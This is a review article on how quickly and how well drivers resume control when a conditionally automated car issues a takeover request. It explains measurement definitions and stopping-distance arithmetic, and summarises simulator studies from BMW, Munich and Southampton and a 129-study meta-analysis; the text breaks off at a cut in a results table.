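# How quickly and how well drivers take over from conditionally automated cars

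## What a takeover is and how it is measured

A conditionally automated car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and leaves the driver free to read, watch a film or answer messages. It cannot handle some situations, such as roadworks or faded lane markings. As it approaches one, it issues a takeover request, which is a sound, message or vibration telling the driver to resume driving, usually within seconds. A takeover is the driver's return to the controls. Researchers have studied takeovers mostly in driving simulators, looking at how soon drivers respond and how well they then drive. The findings on both depend heavily on which measures the researchers choose.

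### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the usual scale of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could).

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed but recognises only some road events, so the driver watches for the rest and corrects the system without waiting for a prompt. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, including watching the road, while conditions stay within its design limits, and the driver does not need to supervise it.

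SAE International does expect a Level 3 driver to be receptive. It compares this to the way a person can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. Similarly, a Level 3 driver may ignore the road but must notice a takeover request, as well as an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. The first part of *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the international standards body ISO, gives sleep as an example of a state that is commonly unacceptable at both levels.

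Level 3 is the only level at which safety depends on a driver who is allowed to look away from the road. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching, and at Level 4 the car can stop safely without help, so the occupant can safely sleep. Some Level 3 cars can also stop safely on their own in some conditions, but the definition of Level 3 does not require this. It relies on the car asking the driver to take over early enough. SAE International calls for "sufficient time" but does not specify how many seconds that is, and much of the research on takeovers is in effect an attempt to find that number.

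Manufacturers assign a feature's level according to what they designed it to do, and careless use does not change that level. A Level 2 driver absorbed in a phone is still responsible for driving, and a Level 3 driver who has dozed off is still responsible for taking over when the car requests it. In a crash report, watching a film therefore counts as misuse at Level 2 but as part of the intended use at Level 3.

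More Level 3 cars are coming. General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei, with deliveries planned for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). A mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect in July 2027, will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). Driver monitoring is also used at Level 2, to check that the driver is supervising; ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) describes the existing systems.

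### From the request to steady driving

How much warning a driver can get depends on the kind of limit the car is approaching. ISO distinguishes three kinds. The car can announce some limits long in advance, such as the motorway exit on a planned route. Others, such as roadworks the system cannot handle, leave limited time. The third kind calls for an immediate response because it lies at the edge of what the sensors can detect. Roadworks are the typical Level 3 case. The immediate kind is typical of Level 2, and so is silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without warning and the driver has to notice the car's odd behaviour.

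The levels also differ in what happens after a request. In the report's second part, on the design of experiments, ISO notes that a Level 2 system may switch off as soon as it has issued the request, while a Level 3 system goes on driving for a while. If the driver does nothing, the Level 3 car may start a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. (United Nations rules, which call the request a transition demand, normally have the car wait at least ten seconds before it does so.)

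A driver may be reading on a tablet when the car detects a closed lane ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up at the road, puts the tablet down, and moves a hand to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. Meanwhile, the driver tries to work out why the car made the request, where the other cars are and whether the next lane is free. The driver then deliberately steers or brakes for the first time and completes the manoeuvre, after which the driving gradually steadies.

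Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers and divided the takeover into three stages. In orientation, the driver notices the request and shifts attention to the road. In initialisation, the driver decides what to do and begins to act, and in execution, the driver carries out the manoeuvre. Actual behaviour is less orderly. Drivers can brake before they know why, and they tend to put their hands back on the wheel quickly but take longer to understand the situation. Understanding is also the hardest step to time. An eye tracker can time the first look at the road or the side mirror, and a camera can time when a hand touches the wheel, but neither can record when the driver understands the situation.

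The end of a takeover is also hard to define. ISO (2018), in an earlier edition of its report, described a "control stabilization phase" after the driver's intervention, when a person may drive worse than usual, and acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell where the intervention ends and this phase begins. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to time the phase in two simulator experiments. Steering and speed settled in eight to ten seconds, but in both experiments skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing more than ten seconds after the takeover. The average warning in the literature they reviewed was six seconds. If those figures hold more widely, a driver who gets a typical warning is still settling down after the car would have reached the hazard.

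### When the clock stops

Researchers agree that takeover time starts at the takeover request but disagree about when it ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, follows the ISO 21959 documents in defining takeover time as the interval from the takeover request until the start of manual driving. The review found that some researchers take "the start of manual driving" to mean physical readiness, such as a hand back on the wheel or a press of the button that switches to manual driving, while others take it to mean the first conscious steering or braking that affects the car.

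Liang and colleagues prefer deliberate input, partly because the time people need to become physically ready hardly varies from one situation to another. This may be because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who stops timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel could therefore find no difference between an easy takeover and a hard one, even if drivers spent much longer deciding what to do in the hard one.

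The British standards body BSI (2023) defines takeover time as ending at a "significant intentional intervention", usually made with the wheel, the pedals or a deactivation switch. A driver may well press the switch on purpose before knowing where to steer, so this definition does not fully settle when a driver has taken over.

Researchers cannot record a driver's intention directly, so they use a threshold to identify the first deliberate input. The most common is a steering-wheel angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed to 10% of its travel, whichever the driver reaches first. But among ten studies listed by Cao and colleagues, the steering threshold ranges from 0.25 to 10 degrees and the brake threshold from 0.036% to 10%. Of the 71 papers, 30 reported the time until the automation switched off, 25 the time until the first manoeuvre and 14 the time until a hand or foot was back on the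 controls. Papers also define "reaction time" differently, with one measuring it to the start of the manoeuvre and another to hand contact.

In an invented example, a driver touches the wheel 1.5 s after the request, starts to turn it at 2.5 s, and turns it at a steady 10 degrees per second. The takeover time for this same response is 1.5 s if measured by hand contact, just over 2.5 s with a steering threshold of 0.25 degrees, 2.7 s with a threshold of 2 degrees, and 3.5 s with a threshold of 10 degrees. Neither extreme is a good choice, since a very low threshold may pick up the jolt of a hand landing on the wheel and a very high one misses a gentle correction.

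Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the quick end and a minority taking far longer. A system designed around the mean would not give that minority enough time, so the slow tail of the distribution deserves at least as much attention as its middle.

### The time budget and the last moment to brake

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the car would reach the hazard, or the limit of what the automation can handle, if it kept its speed and lane. Experiments often use a budget of seven seconds. A driver who responds in 3 s has not necessarily coped with a 5 s budget, because the car also needs time to stop.

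Take a stationary obstacle. With a budget *B* and a speed *v*, the car is a distance *vB* away from it at the moment of the request. Braking to a standstill with a constant deceleration *a* uses up a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). If the driver begins to brake at time *t* and stops exactly at the obstacle, then

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *vB*, and so *t* = *B* − *v*/(2*a*).

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a car covers 233 m in a 7 s budget and 167 m in a 5 s budget. Hard braking on a dry road slows it at about 8 m/s², so its stopping distance equals the distance it would cover in 2.1 s at its initial speed, *v*/(2*a*). To stop before the obstacle, the driver must be braking fully within 4.9 s of the request in the 7 s case and within 2.9 s in the 5 s case. A driver who takes 3 s in the 5 s case hits the obstacle at low speed.

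| Speed | Time budget | Distance at the request | Latest start of braking at 8 m/s² | Latest start of braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 7 s | 233 m | 4.9 s | 3.7 s |
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 167 m | 2.9 s | 1.7 s |
| 80 km/h | 7 s | 156 m | 5.6 s | 4.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 5 s | 111 m | 3.6 s | 2.8 s |

Cutting the budget from 7 s to 5 s shortens it by less than a third, but at 120 km/h it removes about 40% of the time a driver has to look up, understand and decide, and more than half if the braking is gentler. Differences in definition also matter more with the 5 s budget, because the second or so between a threshold of 0.25 degrees and one of 10 degrees is about a third of the 2.9 s available.

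Speed matters as well, because the time lost to braking grows in proportion to it. This may be part of the reason for a result that Liang and colleagues cite, in which a 7 s budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. (A budget can be too long: drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.)

The formula gives a best case because it assumes full braking from the first instant, whereas real drivers take a moment to build up pressure on the pedal. A driver can also steer around the obstacle. If the time budget is 7 s and a lane change takes 3 s, the driver has to begin it within the first 4 s. Checking that the next lane is free takes up part of that time.

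### How good was the takeover?

ISO treats takeover performance as time and quality together. Quality needs its own measures because a driver can respond quickly but swerve without looking. Crashes are the simplest measure of quality, but a coarse one. If none of 30 participants crashes, the true crash rate in that situation could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

Researchers mostly look at how close the driver came to a collision and how rough the manoeuvre was. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Its lowest value during the takeover, the minimum time to collision, appears in 17 of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed. Peak acceleration, whether forwards, backwards or sideways, indicates how near the tyres came to the limit of their grip. Lane deviation, usually the standard deviation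 of the car's position in its lane, was the most common quality measure, used in 19 papers. Three papers reported the time to the driver's first glance at the side mirror, which is needed before a safe lane change. Researchers can also measure how long the driver takes to stabilise, though the result depends on whether they use steering or heart rate.

These measures can rank the same drivers in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, three drivers are travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary obstacle when they receive a takeover request with a 7 s budget. All three first act 3 s after the request, 133 m from the obstacle, so their takeover times are identical.

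- Anna brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 22 m short. Her minimum time to collision is 3.0 s.
- Ben brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 64 m short. His never drops below 4.0 s.
- Carla checks her mirror, keeps her speed and moves over, and is clear of the blocked lane 3 s later. Hers falls to 1.0 s.

(For the two who braked, the minimum time to collision is √(2*m*/*a*), where *m* is the distance left when the car has stopped.) Ben did best on minimum time to collision but worst on peak acceleration, and a car following closely might have run into him. Carla may have made the best takeover of the three, yet she had the worst minimum time to collision and, simply because she changed lanes, the largest lane deviation.

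Liang and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on minimum time to collision alone: drivers often achieve a long one by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant and may discourage them from using the automation. A more serious problem than discomfort seems to be that a group's average depends on how many drivers braked and how many steered. A warning that only leads more drivers to brake instead of steer could therefore be mistaken for a safer one. Careful experimenters report several measures and report braking and steering separately. Mirror checks need similar caution, because a glance does not prove that the driver took anything in, and skipping one has no consequences if the experimenter has left the next lane empty.

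### Simulators, test tracks and hidden drivers

The setting limits what an experiment can show. ISO calls the choice of setting a "realism-to-safety trade-off". In a simulator, researchers can put the same obstacle at the same distance in front of every participant, and they can safely let people crash and test sleepy drivers. But participants know they can't be hurt, and even a good moving simulator reproduces only part of what hard braking feels like. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

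On a test track, the car, the forces and some of the fear are real, and a soft dummy can stand in for the obstacle. However, there is little or no other traffic, and people who have come to a closed track for an experiment may well expect something to happen.

Many of the real-car experiments use a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a car that seems to drive itself but is driven by a hidden person. Researchers can use it to study a form of automation before anyone has built it, with ordinary people in the driver's seat, on a track or in public traffic. The method works only as long as participants believe the car is driving itself. Researchers cannot ethically stage a near-crash among other road users, so planned takeovers on public roads are calm, both in Wizard-of-Oz vehicles and in real Level 3 cars. Researchers can use these takeovers to measure when drivers look up and take the wheel in ordinary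 traffic, but can learn little from them about whether those drivers would have avoided a collision.

A single session in any of these settings also misses the effect of habit, because most participants get a short period of practice but not months of uneventful driving. ISO warns that long experience with a system that rarely hands back control can make drivers over-trusting and complacent, and so worsen their takeovers, whereas a short period of practice tends to improve them.

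## The 2013 BMW simulator experiment: five or seven seconds of warning

In *“Take over!”*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied how early a car must prompt a driver who has stopped watching the road to take over. They compared time budgets of 5 s and 7 s in a moving simulator at BMW, using a system that German researchers then called highly automated, which corresponds to Level 3. Later experiments reused the scenario and measures, but researchers in Southampton objected that designers need to know the full range of takeover times, not only the averages.

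### A crash behind the car in front

The 32 people in the automated group were BMW employees with a mean age of 27.6. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. To keep their eyes off the road, the researchers gave them a standard visual search task in 30-second bouts, with a minute's break in between and a score graph to motivate them. Half did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console, which made no significant difference.

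Each participant's car drove at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. After about 14 minutes, a takeover request sounded while the participant was busy with the task. At the same moment, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash. The crash was 167 m ahead (5 s) for half of the participants and 233 m ahead (7 s) for the other half. The driver could stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept clear of traffic. A later test-track experiment in Gothenburg instead warned drivers before the hazard appeared.

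A separate group of 17 BMW employees drove the same route manually. They had no search task and heard no warning tone, so their only cue was what they saw through the windscreen.

Gold and colleagues then excluded four automated drivers because the eye tracker showed that the accident scene had caught their attention, and four manual drivers because of simulator sickness or technical problems. That left 15 automated drivers in the 5 s condition and 13 in the 7 s condition, but only five manual drivers in the 5 s condition and eight in the 7 s condition. One of the five manual drivers steered or braked 3.7 s before the car in front moved, either by accident or after spotting the crash early. Because the group is so small, including this driver lowers its average response time from 1.23 s to 0.24 s.

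### Faster but rougher responses

The researchers measured how long drivers took to turn the steering wheel 2 degrees or press the brake pedal 10% of its travel, the thresholds now usually used to identify the first deliberate response. Drivers with 5 s of warning began to brake after 2.06 s on average and to steer after 2.27 s. With 7 s of warning, the averages were 3.10 s and 3.65 s.

So, at least among those who braked, drivers with two extra seconds of warning took about one second longer to respond, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. Assuming braking at 8 m/s², the stopping formula in the previous section shows that the average braking driver started 0.9 s before the last possible moment in the 5 s group and 1.8 s before it in the 7 s group.

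The 7 s group may have responded later partly because drivers who looked up at once could see the crash but could not yet tell how soon the car would reach it. People judge this from how fast an object's image grows. Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the BMW data in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* and calculated that, at this speed, the image of an obstacle 3 m wide and 167 m away grows by 0.2 degrees per second, slightly more than the 0.17 degrees per second drivers need for a reasonable estimate. At 233 m, the 7 s group's distance at the request, the image grows half as fast and does not reach the threshold until 1.5 s later.

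Drivers also seem to adjust their pace to how urgent the situation looks. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos in a simulator while their car followed another at 80 km/h. At the takeover request, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Participants took about 3.1 s on average to press the button for manual driving, whatever the car ahead did. But the time from the button to the first real use of a pedal or the wheel fell from 5.3 s when the car ahead kept its speed to 3.7 s when it braked at 2 m/s² and 2.7 s at 4 m/s². A takeover time measured when drivers have plenty of time is therefore partly the time they choose to take, not just the time they need.

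In the BMW experiment, most automated drivers used the brake with either budget, though fewer did so with 7 s. Gold and colleagues interpret the braking as a way of buying time, by drivers who did not yet know what to do. Five seconds seems to have overwhelmed three drivers, who came to a needless full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Many of those who moved to the middle lane looked in the side mirror and signalled, but only a minority in either group looked over a shoulder to check the blind spot. On a real motorway, a car there could have turned some of these lane changes into collisions. (The manual drivers wore no eye tracker, so nobody knows whether they checked any better.)

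The researchers' main measure of quality was peak acceleration. A tyre can transmit only a limited force to the road, and braking and cornering draw on the same supply. If *x* is the car's acceleration forwards or backwards and *y* its acceleration sideways, the total is

*a* = √(*x*² + *y*²).

On a graph of longitudinal against lateral acceleration, the limit of grip is roughly a circle, and the tyres get closer to sliding as the car approaches its edge. The simulated car could brake at up to about 11 m/s². A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² while swerving at 8 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 10 m/s², which is closer to the limit than either action alone.

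| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean start of braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | not reported | not reported |
| Mean start of steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | not reported | not reported |
| Mean peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

With the same time budget, drivers taking over from automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers, and both differences were statistically significant. Even with 7 s, they reached about twice the peak of manual drivers who had 5 s. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less warning respond faster but generally worse, and that 7 s is not enough for them to perform as well as manual drivers.

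The reanalysis by Happee and colleagues, which pooled the automated and manual drivers from 2013, supports the finding that drivers respond faster with less warning. The first response came after 1.81 s with 5 s of warning and after 2.38 s with 7 s, a significant difference. The evidence that they respond less well is weaker. Peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two automated groups (p = 0.419), and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 4.0 m/s² in favour of the longer warning to 1.7 m/s² in favour of the shorter one. The remaining evidence for worse quality at 5 s is the heavier use of the brake, the missing checks and the swerves onto the hard shoulder, among 28 people.

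### What the manual drivers had in their favour

When the crash came into view, the manual drivers had their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel, and no other task to put down. They could also see the car in front swerve. They lacked only the warning tone, which Gold and colleagues expected would have made them even faster.

This is a reasonable benchmark for a designer who wants to know whether a takeover is as safe as attentive driving, but it mixes the effect of automation with the effect of looking at a tablet. A person who drove manually while doing the search task might also have done badly.

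Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*, ran a better-matched comparison in the same simulator, with 48 BMW employees in three groups of 16. One group drove manually while doing a memory task, keeping track of items from two steps earlier. The other two groups did a task while the car drove itself, one the same memory task and the other the visual search task. Everyone met four blocked lanes with a budget of 7 s, and everyone, including the manual drivers, heard the same tone. The obstacle appeared suddenly as the tone sounded. Gold and Bengler (2014), in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, recommend this method despite the small loss of realism, because manual and automated drivers then see the hazard at exactly the same moment.

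The manual drivers were still quicker. Happee and colleagues pooled the 243 evasive manoeuvres from both experiments and estimated that automation delayed the first steering or braking by 0.64 s. In the 2014 data, manual drivers responded after 1.78 s on average, compared with 2.40 s for automated drivers with the memory task and 2.41 s for those with the search task. The memory-task group had looked at the road almost continuously, so looking away cannot explain the delay. These drivers had their hands and feet off the controls and may also have been less engaged with the traffic ahead, but the experiment cannot separate those two explanations.

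The gap in peak acceleration between manual and automated drivers, however, almost disappeared. In the reanalysed 2013 data, manual drivers averaged 3.07 m/s² and automated drivers 6.49 m/s². Sideways acceleration was practically the same in both groups, at about 2.6 m/s², so the whole difference came from braking. In 2014, manual drivers and automated drivers with the memory task both averaged 5.58 m/s², while automated drivers with the search task averaged 5.91 m/s².

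Manual drivers braked much harder in 2014 than in 2013, and the dense traffic in one of the four events doesn't fully explain the difference. In the other three, their peak braking still averaged between 3.2 and 4.2 m/s², against 1.2 m/s² in 2013. The tone is a plausible cause, since a sudden warning may well make people brake whether or not a car has been driving for them. The memory task and the abrupt appearance of the obstacle could also have contributed. In any case, the doubling or tripling of acceleration in 2013 probably reflects who was braking, and why, more than a loss of skill after automated driving.

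Some loss of safety margin remains. In the 2014 experiment, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.87 s for manual drivers, 2.37 s for automated drivers with the memory task and 1.94 s for those with the search task. Automation still had a significant effect on this measure after Happee and colleagues allowed for the later start. Its effect on how hard people steered was no longer significant after the same correction, and drivers in every 2014 group passed the obstacle with about the same average clearance. Automated drivers thus steered about as precisely as manual ones, but later and closer to the obstacle.

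These results are not independent. Both experiments used BMW employees in the same simulator, several researchers worked on both, and the reanalysis includes the original data.

### The 2012 experiment with four, six and eight seconds

A year before the BMW experiment, Damböck, Farid and colleagues (2012), in *Übernahmezeiten beim hochautomatisierten Fahren* (takeover times in highly automated driving), tested time budgets shorter and longer than 7 s. Their 32 participants were older and more varied in age, from 22 to 73 years, and sat in a fixed simulator at the Technical University of Munich. While the car drove at 100 km/h, they used a two-handed game controller to chase a moving target on a laptop beside them. The task ran without pauses, and their pay depended on their performance in it.

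Each driver went through three situations with 4, 6 and 8 s of warning, and once more while driving manually without distraction. In one, the lane markings vanished on a curve and the driver only had to keep the car on course. In another, the right lane ended and the driver had to move into a gap in traffic. In the third, the road split into three lanes and a sign showed which side to take.

| Drivers who made an error, out of 32 | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Manual |
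|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings vanish | 0 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| Lane ends | 27 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Road splits | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

Four seconds was enough for every driver when they only had to steer along the road. When they had to check traffic and change lanes, they made significantly more errors than in manual driving with both 4 s and 6 s. With 8 s the difference was no longer significant, and Damböck and colleagues concluded that drivers then matched their manual performance. That conclusion is generous, because drivers still made nine errors with 8 s, compared with four in manual driving, and a sample of 32 could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

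The answer also depends on what counts as an error. Most of the errors were late lane changes. Where the lane ended, 27 drivers given 4 s moved over too late, but none of them hit the barrier or the cones further on. If only missed lane changes and those in the wrong direction count as errors, 6 s was enough where the road split. Comfort ratings also supported 6 s. Drivers found 6 s more comfortable than 4 s in two of the three situations, and 8 s brought no detectable further gain in any of the three.

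Two features of the design probably increased the required time. The researchers asked participants to make the takeover as comfortable as possible and to avoid emergency manoeuvres, so, by their own account, they measured the time drivers want rather than the time they need. They also do not mention hiding the end of the lane from manual drivers until the last few seconds, as the 2013 experiment did with the crash, so these drivers may have had longer to prepare.

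Gold and Bengler used the 2012 and 2013 results to recommend more than 7 s of warning for visually distracted drivers. Radlmayr and colleagues, who had a better-matched manual group, found 7 s reasonable when the neighbouring lanes were empty.

### Traffic in the next lane

In one of the four events in the 2014 experiment, the obstacle stood in the middle lane, with about 30 vehicles per kilometre on either side. Cars blocked the way around it for the first 2 to 3 s after the tone, during which braking was the only safe option.

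Eight of the 16 drivers who had been doing the visual search task crashed, compared with 3 of 16 with the memory task and 4 of 16 manual drivers. In the three events without traffic, only the search-task group crashed, four times in total. In dense traffic, drivers took an average of 2.32 s to respond when driving manually, 2.92 s after automated driving with the memory task and 2.71 s after automated driving with the search task. In the pooled data, Happee and colleagues estimated that traffic delayed responses by 0.67 s, about as much as automation did.

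The takeover can't explain all of the crashes, because a quarter of the manual drivers crashed too. The event was very hard to manage even without a takeover. Still, the result shows that 7 s of warning is harder to work with when the next lane is full. The 2013 experiment tested an easier case, in which the middle lane was free. A system that sets its time budget without considering the surrounding traffic will sometimes give drivers too little time.

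Repetition had the opposite effect, with drivers responding 0.16 s sooner at each further event. Happee and colleagues suspect that presenting four similar emergencies within an hour exaggerated the learning. A driver on the road might go months between requests, so the first response is more informative than the later ones.

### Three seconds of warning

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) tested a time budget of 3 s as well as 5 s. Forty university students and teachers, aged 22 to 37, sat at a desktop simulator with a single monitor and a gaming steering wheel. The simulated car drove at 88 km/h until a voice said "Danger, take over". The driver then had to press a button, steer around an obstacle vehicle and return to the original lane. Each driver did this with both budgets, in traffic below and above 20 vehicles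 per kilometre.

At that speed, the car travels 73 m in 3 s. The stopping formula implies that a driver who wants to stop in the lane must be braking fully within about 1.5 s.

| | 5 s, light traffic | 3 s, light traffic | 5 s, dense traffic | 3 s, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to button press | 1.10 s | 0.94 s | 1.03 s | 0.88 s |
| Button press to return to lane | 6.9 s | 7.6 s | 8.8 s | 9.7 s |
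| Return to lane until automation back on | 2.9 s | 4.4 s | 4.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Average speed while avoiding the obstacle | 65 km/h | 53 km/h | 53 km/h | 45 km/h |

Drivers pressed the button only 0.15 s sooner with five seconds of warning than with seven. They had no other task to put down, and with four takeovers in about eight minutes they can hardly have been surprised, so they had little room to react faster. After the button press, drivers with less warning or more traffic slowed down more, took longer to get around the obstacle, and waited longer before handing control back to the car.

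Li and colleagues stopped any trial that ended in a collision and deleted its data, so the averages include only successful takeovers. The experiment therefore cannot show how often 3 s of warning is too short. The averages for 3 s in dense traffic, where crashes were presumably most common, are likely to overstate how well drivers took over.

Li and colleagues also cite an experiment with time budgets of 3, 4 and 5 s. The budget had no effect on reaction time, but acceleration was significantly higher with 3 s and 4 s than with 5 s. This fits the idea that reaction time has a floor. Between 7 s and 5 s, drivers can make up for part of the lost warning by deciding sooner, but below 5 s they can't decide much sooner and have to brake and steer harder instead.

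## The Southampton experiment and the meta-analysis of 129 studies: how widely takeover times vary

In the Munich and BMW experiments, drivers had between four and eight seconds to deal with a crash, a closed lane or a fork in the road. Many takeovers should be less urgent, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found very little research on such routine takeovers, so they measured how long drivers take when nothing forces them to hurry. Drivers took from about 1.9 to 25.7 s. Two years later, a meta-analysis combined the results of 129 studies to find out what makes the average takeover time longer or shorter.

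### Taking over without a deadline

The 26 participants, 16 men and 10 women aged 20 to 52, sat in a fixed simulator in Southampton while their car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 s, an icon and a computer-generated voice asked them either to resume control or to hand it back to the car. Each person monitored the automation on one drive and read a magazine on another, with about a dozen takeovers per drive. No emergency followed a request, and the car kept driving itself until the participant pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console. The researchers had told everyone to press it only when they felt safe.

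Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, reports these times:

| Request to button press | Watching the automation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Width of the middle half of the times | 1.63 s | 2.39 s |
| Shortest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 s to the median takeover time, a significant difference, partly because drivers had to put down the magazine. But the longest response came from a driver who was not reading, so distraction can't explain the extremes. Eriksson suggests that drivers waited until they were ready to switch. The times for handing control to the car fit this idea. The median was 4.2 to 4.4 s and one driver took almost 24 s, even though someone who is already driving doesn't have to look up and work out what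 the traffic is doing. Much of the spread therefore seems to come from drivers choosing when to switch.

The famous range also depends on only two of roughly 600 takeovers, the fastest and the slowest. When drivers were not reading the magazine, the middle half of the times lay within 1.6 s of one another. Overall, the experiment found a fairly tight cluster of times with a few very late responses. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of takeovers are complete, would be more useful to a designer than the single slowest time. Eriksson points to a similar custom in the design of seats and controls, where engineers usually aim to fit everyone from a small woman (5th percentile) to a large man (95th percentile).

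Two features of the experiment limit comparison with others. Timing ended when drivers pressed the button, not when they first deliberately steered or braked. Eriksson classes the system as Level 3, but the researchers reminded participants that they were responsible for safe driving at all times, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty. People who believe they may ignore the road could well take longer to resume control.

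Eriksson and Stanton mainly wanted to stop designers from using results from emergencies to set the warning time for routine takeovers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a short lead time, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such reactions may be acceptable when drivers have to avoid a crash, but not when the car is approaching its exit. The experiment did not test a seven-second lead time, so this is a prediction. The practical argument for warning drivers earlier is still strong, because satellite positioning and digital maps already show where an exit or a known construction zone begins. As Eriksson notes in the thesis, there is no benefit in withholding that information from the driver until the last few seconds.

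### How the meta-analysis compared 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car. Of the averages, 458 came from automation at Level 3 or above and 62 from Level 2.

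The averages run from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. Some of this variation arises because the experiments used very different tasks. In one experiment near the fast end, participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 s on average. The slowest average comes from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60 s countdown. This range can't be compared directly with the Southampton range, which describes individual takeovers rather than group averages. The individual times behind the 520 averages must vary even more than the averages do.

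Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways because each has a weakness that the others can partly make up for.

The within-study analysis took pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand, subtracted one average from the other, and averaged these differences across experiments. Because the other conditions stay the same within a pair, the difference can count as an effect of the phone. However, few experiments make any given comparison, so each average draws on only 4 to 17 studies.

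The between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' mean age or the presence of a warning sound, with all the available average takeover times. This uses far more data, but it can mislead when two features tend to occur together. For instance, drivers took 3.43 s on average when they only had to hold a straight course and 2.66 s when they had to decide whether to brake or steer. This is because experimenters tended to put the harder decisions into emergencies, where drivers hurry, not because harder decisions make people faster.

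The last method was a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and allows for each study having its own generally faster or slower times. It predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time *T*. Without the terms for missing data and for individual studies, the equation is

ln *T* = 1.062 + 0.285 *L* − 0.213 *S* − 0.180 *V* + 0.098 *N* + 0.231 *H* − 0.466 *U* + 0.182 *R*.

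Each letter on the right equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not: Level 3 or above (*L*), a warning sound (*S*), vibration (*V*), a visual non-driving task (*N*), a handheld device (*H*), high urgency (*U*) and other road users the driver has to consider (*R*). For medium urgency, −0.219 replaces −0.466.

For a Level 3 driver who is watching a film on a fixed screen when a sound announces an obstacle less than eight seconds away, the terms add up to 0.766, so *T* = e^0.766, or 2.15 s. If the driver is holding a tablet instead, the sum rises by 0.231, which multiplies the time by 1.26 and gives 2.71 s. Because effects multiply, the tablet adds more time when drivers are slower to begin with. In a calm situation, the equation gives 3.43 s without the tablet and 4.32 s with it.

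The equation can be tested against the Southampton experiment. If a magazine counts as a handheld device, the equation implies that reading lengthens takeovers by 39%, and the medians in the experiment differ by 33%. But the predicted times, 3.7 s without reading and 5.2 s with it, are too short, even after allowing for other traffic. Zhang and colleagues may have included the Southampton data, in which case this is not an independent test. The equation seems more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need in a particular car.

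### What makes the average longer or shorter

| Change | Average difference within studies | Estimate from the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | from 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | from 2.15 to 2.71 s |
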